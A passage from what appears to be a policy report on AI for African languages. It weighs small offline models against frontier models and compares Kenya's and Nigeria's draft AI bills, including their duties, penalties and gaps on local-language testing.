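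Local control lowers quality, because models that fit on a phone, such as Tiny Aya, store much less knowledge than frontier models. The organisation could limit this loss by using a frontier model when there is a connection and a small model or a fixed list of danger signs when there is none, but it would then have to pay for and test two systems.

Small models do not bring complete independence either, because most come from foreign companies that write the licences and may stop issuing updates. Government control also differs from user control, since a national government that runs the only good Hausa model could decide which political questions it answers.

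Nigeria has started to build its own models. *NAIS @ 2 Years Impact Story Ecosystem Compilation* (2026), from the national AI centre, NCAIR, lists the launch of the government-backed multilingual model N-ATLAS, six homegrown language models in all, and ₦12 billion for research clusters. To justify further spending, the government would need to show that such models serve Nigerians better than an adapted open model would.

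### What African strategies and draft laws require

The African Union's 2024 Continental AI Strategy calls for fair access, local skills, and data and evaluation suited to African conditions. Oyemike and colleagues say it also mandates impact assessments, but a strategy can't be used to penalise companies that ignore it, and this one doesn't specify how to measure whether a system suits its users. They describe Kenya's national strategy as focused on public-sector skills, localisation and shared data, and Nigeria's as focused on domestic innovation and responsible use by the state. In their judgement, all three leave open who is accountable when a system doesn't suit its users.

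According to the OECD, Nigeria published its strategy in September 2025, with goals for 2025 to 2029 that include social inclusion. Emenike (2026) reported in *Tijani* in March that the strategy still needed final approval from the National Assembly.

Existing law covers only part of the problem. EY (2026) describes Kenya's AI rules as coming largely from general legislation, above all the Data Protection Act. A June 2026 opinion article on allAfrica pointed out that Nigeria's data protection law governs how personal data is handled but largely leaves out discriminatory results from AI systems.

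Kenya and Nigeria both have bills that would go further. Parliament of Kenya's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026) summarises the Kenyan bill, which the parliamentary tracking site Mzalendo lists at the second-reading stage. Nigeria's is the *National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill 2025*, which the Senate has since amended. It was at its third reading in July 2026, according to THISDAY's *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026).

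| | Kenya's bill | Nigeria's bill (2025 text) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Providers and deployers, with most duties for high-risk systems in fields such as health, education and agriculture | Anyone who develops or operates AI for use in Nigeria, including foreign companies |
| Main duties | Assess risks and effects on human rights before deployment; disclose steps against bias; provide human oversight | Design inclusive and accessible systems; explain their limits; detect and reduce discrimination |
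| Maximum penalty | 5 million shillings, two years in prison, or both | ₦10 million or 2% of annual revenue from Nigeria, whichever is higher |
| Possible route to language tests | Regulations on the diversity of datasets and on localisation | Further duties set by the regulator |

Neither list of duties mentions testing in local languages, the time users spend checking answers or the data a task uses. A regulator could argue that a health chatbot that fails in Hausa is neither inclusive nor accessible, but a vendor could dispute this without a specific standard.

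Nigeria's bill comes closer to the fairness argument because it adjusts duties to a company's technical and economic capacity, so OpenAI would have heavier duties than a start-up in Kano. It would also let the regulator order compensation for people harmed by a violation. The 2 per cent penalty exceeds ₦10 million only for companies that earn more than ₦500 million a year in Nigeria, so it would do little to deter a foreign developer with few paying customers there.

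In Kenya, the objection about delay applies most to small deployers. A charity that offered farmers a high-risk chatbot without the required assessment would commit an offence, and any managers who knew could go to prison. Some charities might decide not to offer one. The regulator could reduce that risk by publishing a short standard assessment and using the bill's provision for supervised trials.

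Government purchasing rules could take effect sooner than general duties. Nigeria's new cloud policy would centralise government purchases of cloud services and guarantee a basic level of demand, according to *Nigeria's National Digital Cloud Policy* (2026), a summary by the law firm Templars. A single large buyer could insist on tests in Hausa or limits on data use more easily than separate agencies could. But the policy also requires all new government systems to be "cloud first", which could steer ministries away from the offline tools that clinics without a reliable signal need.
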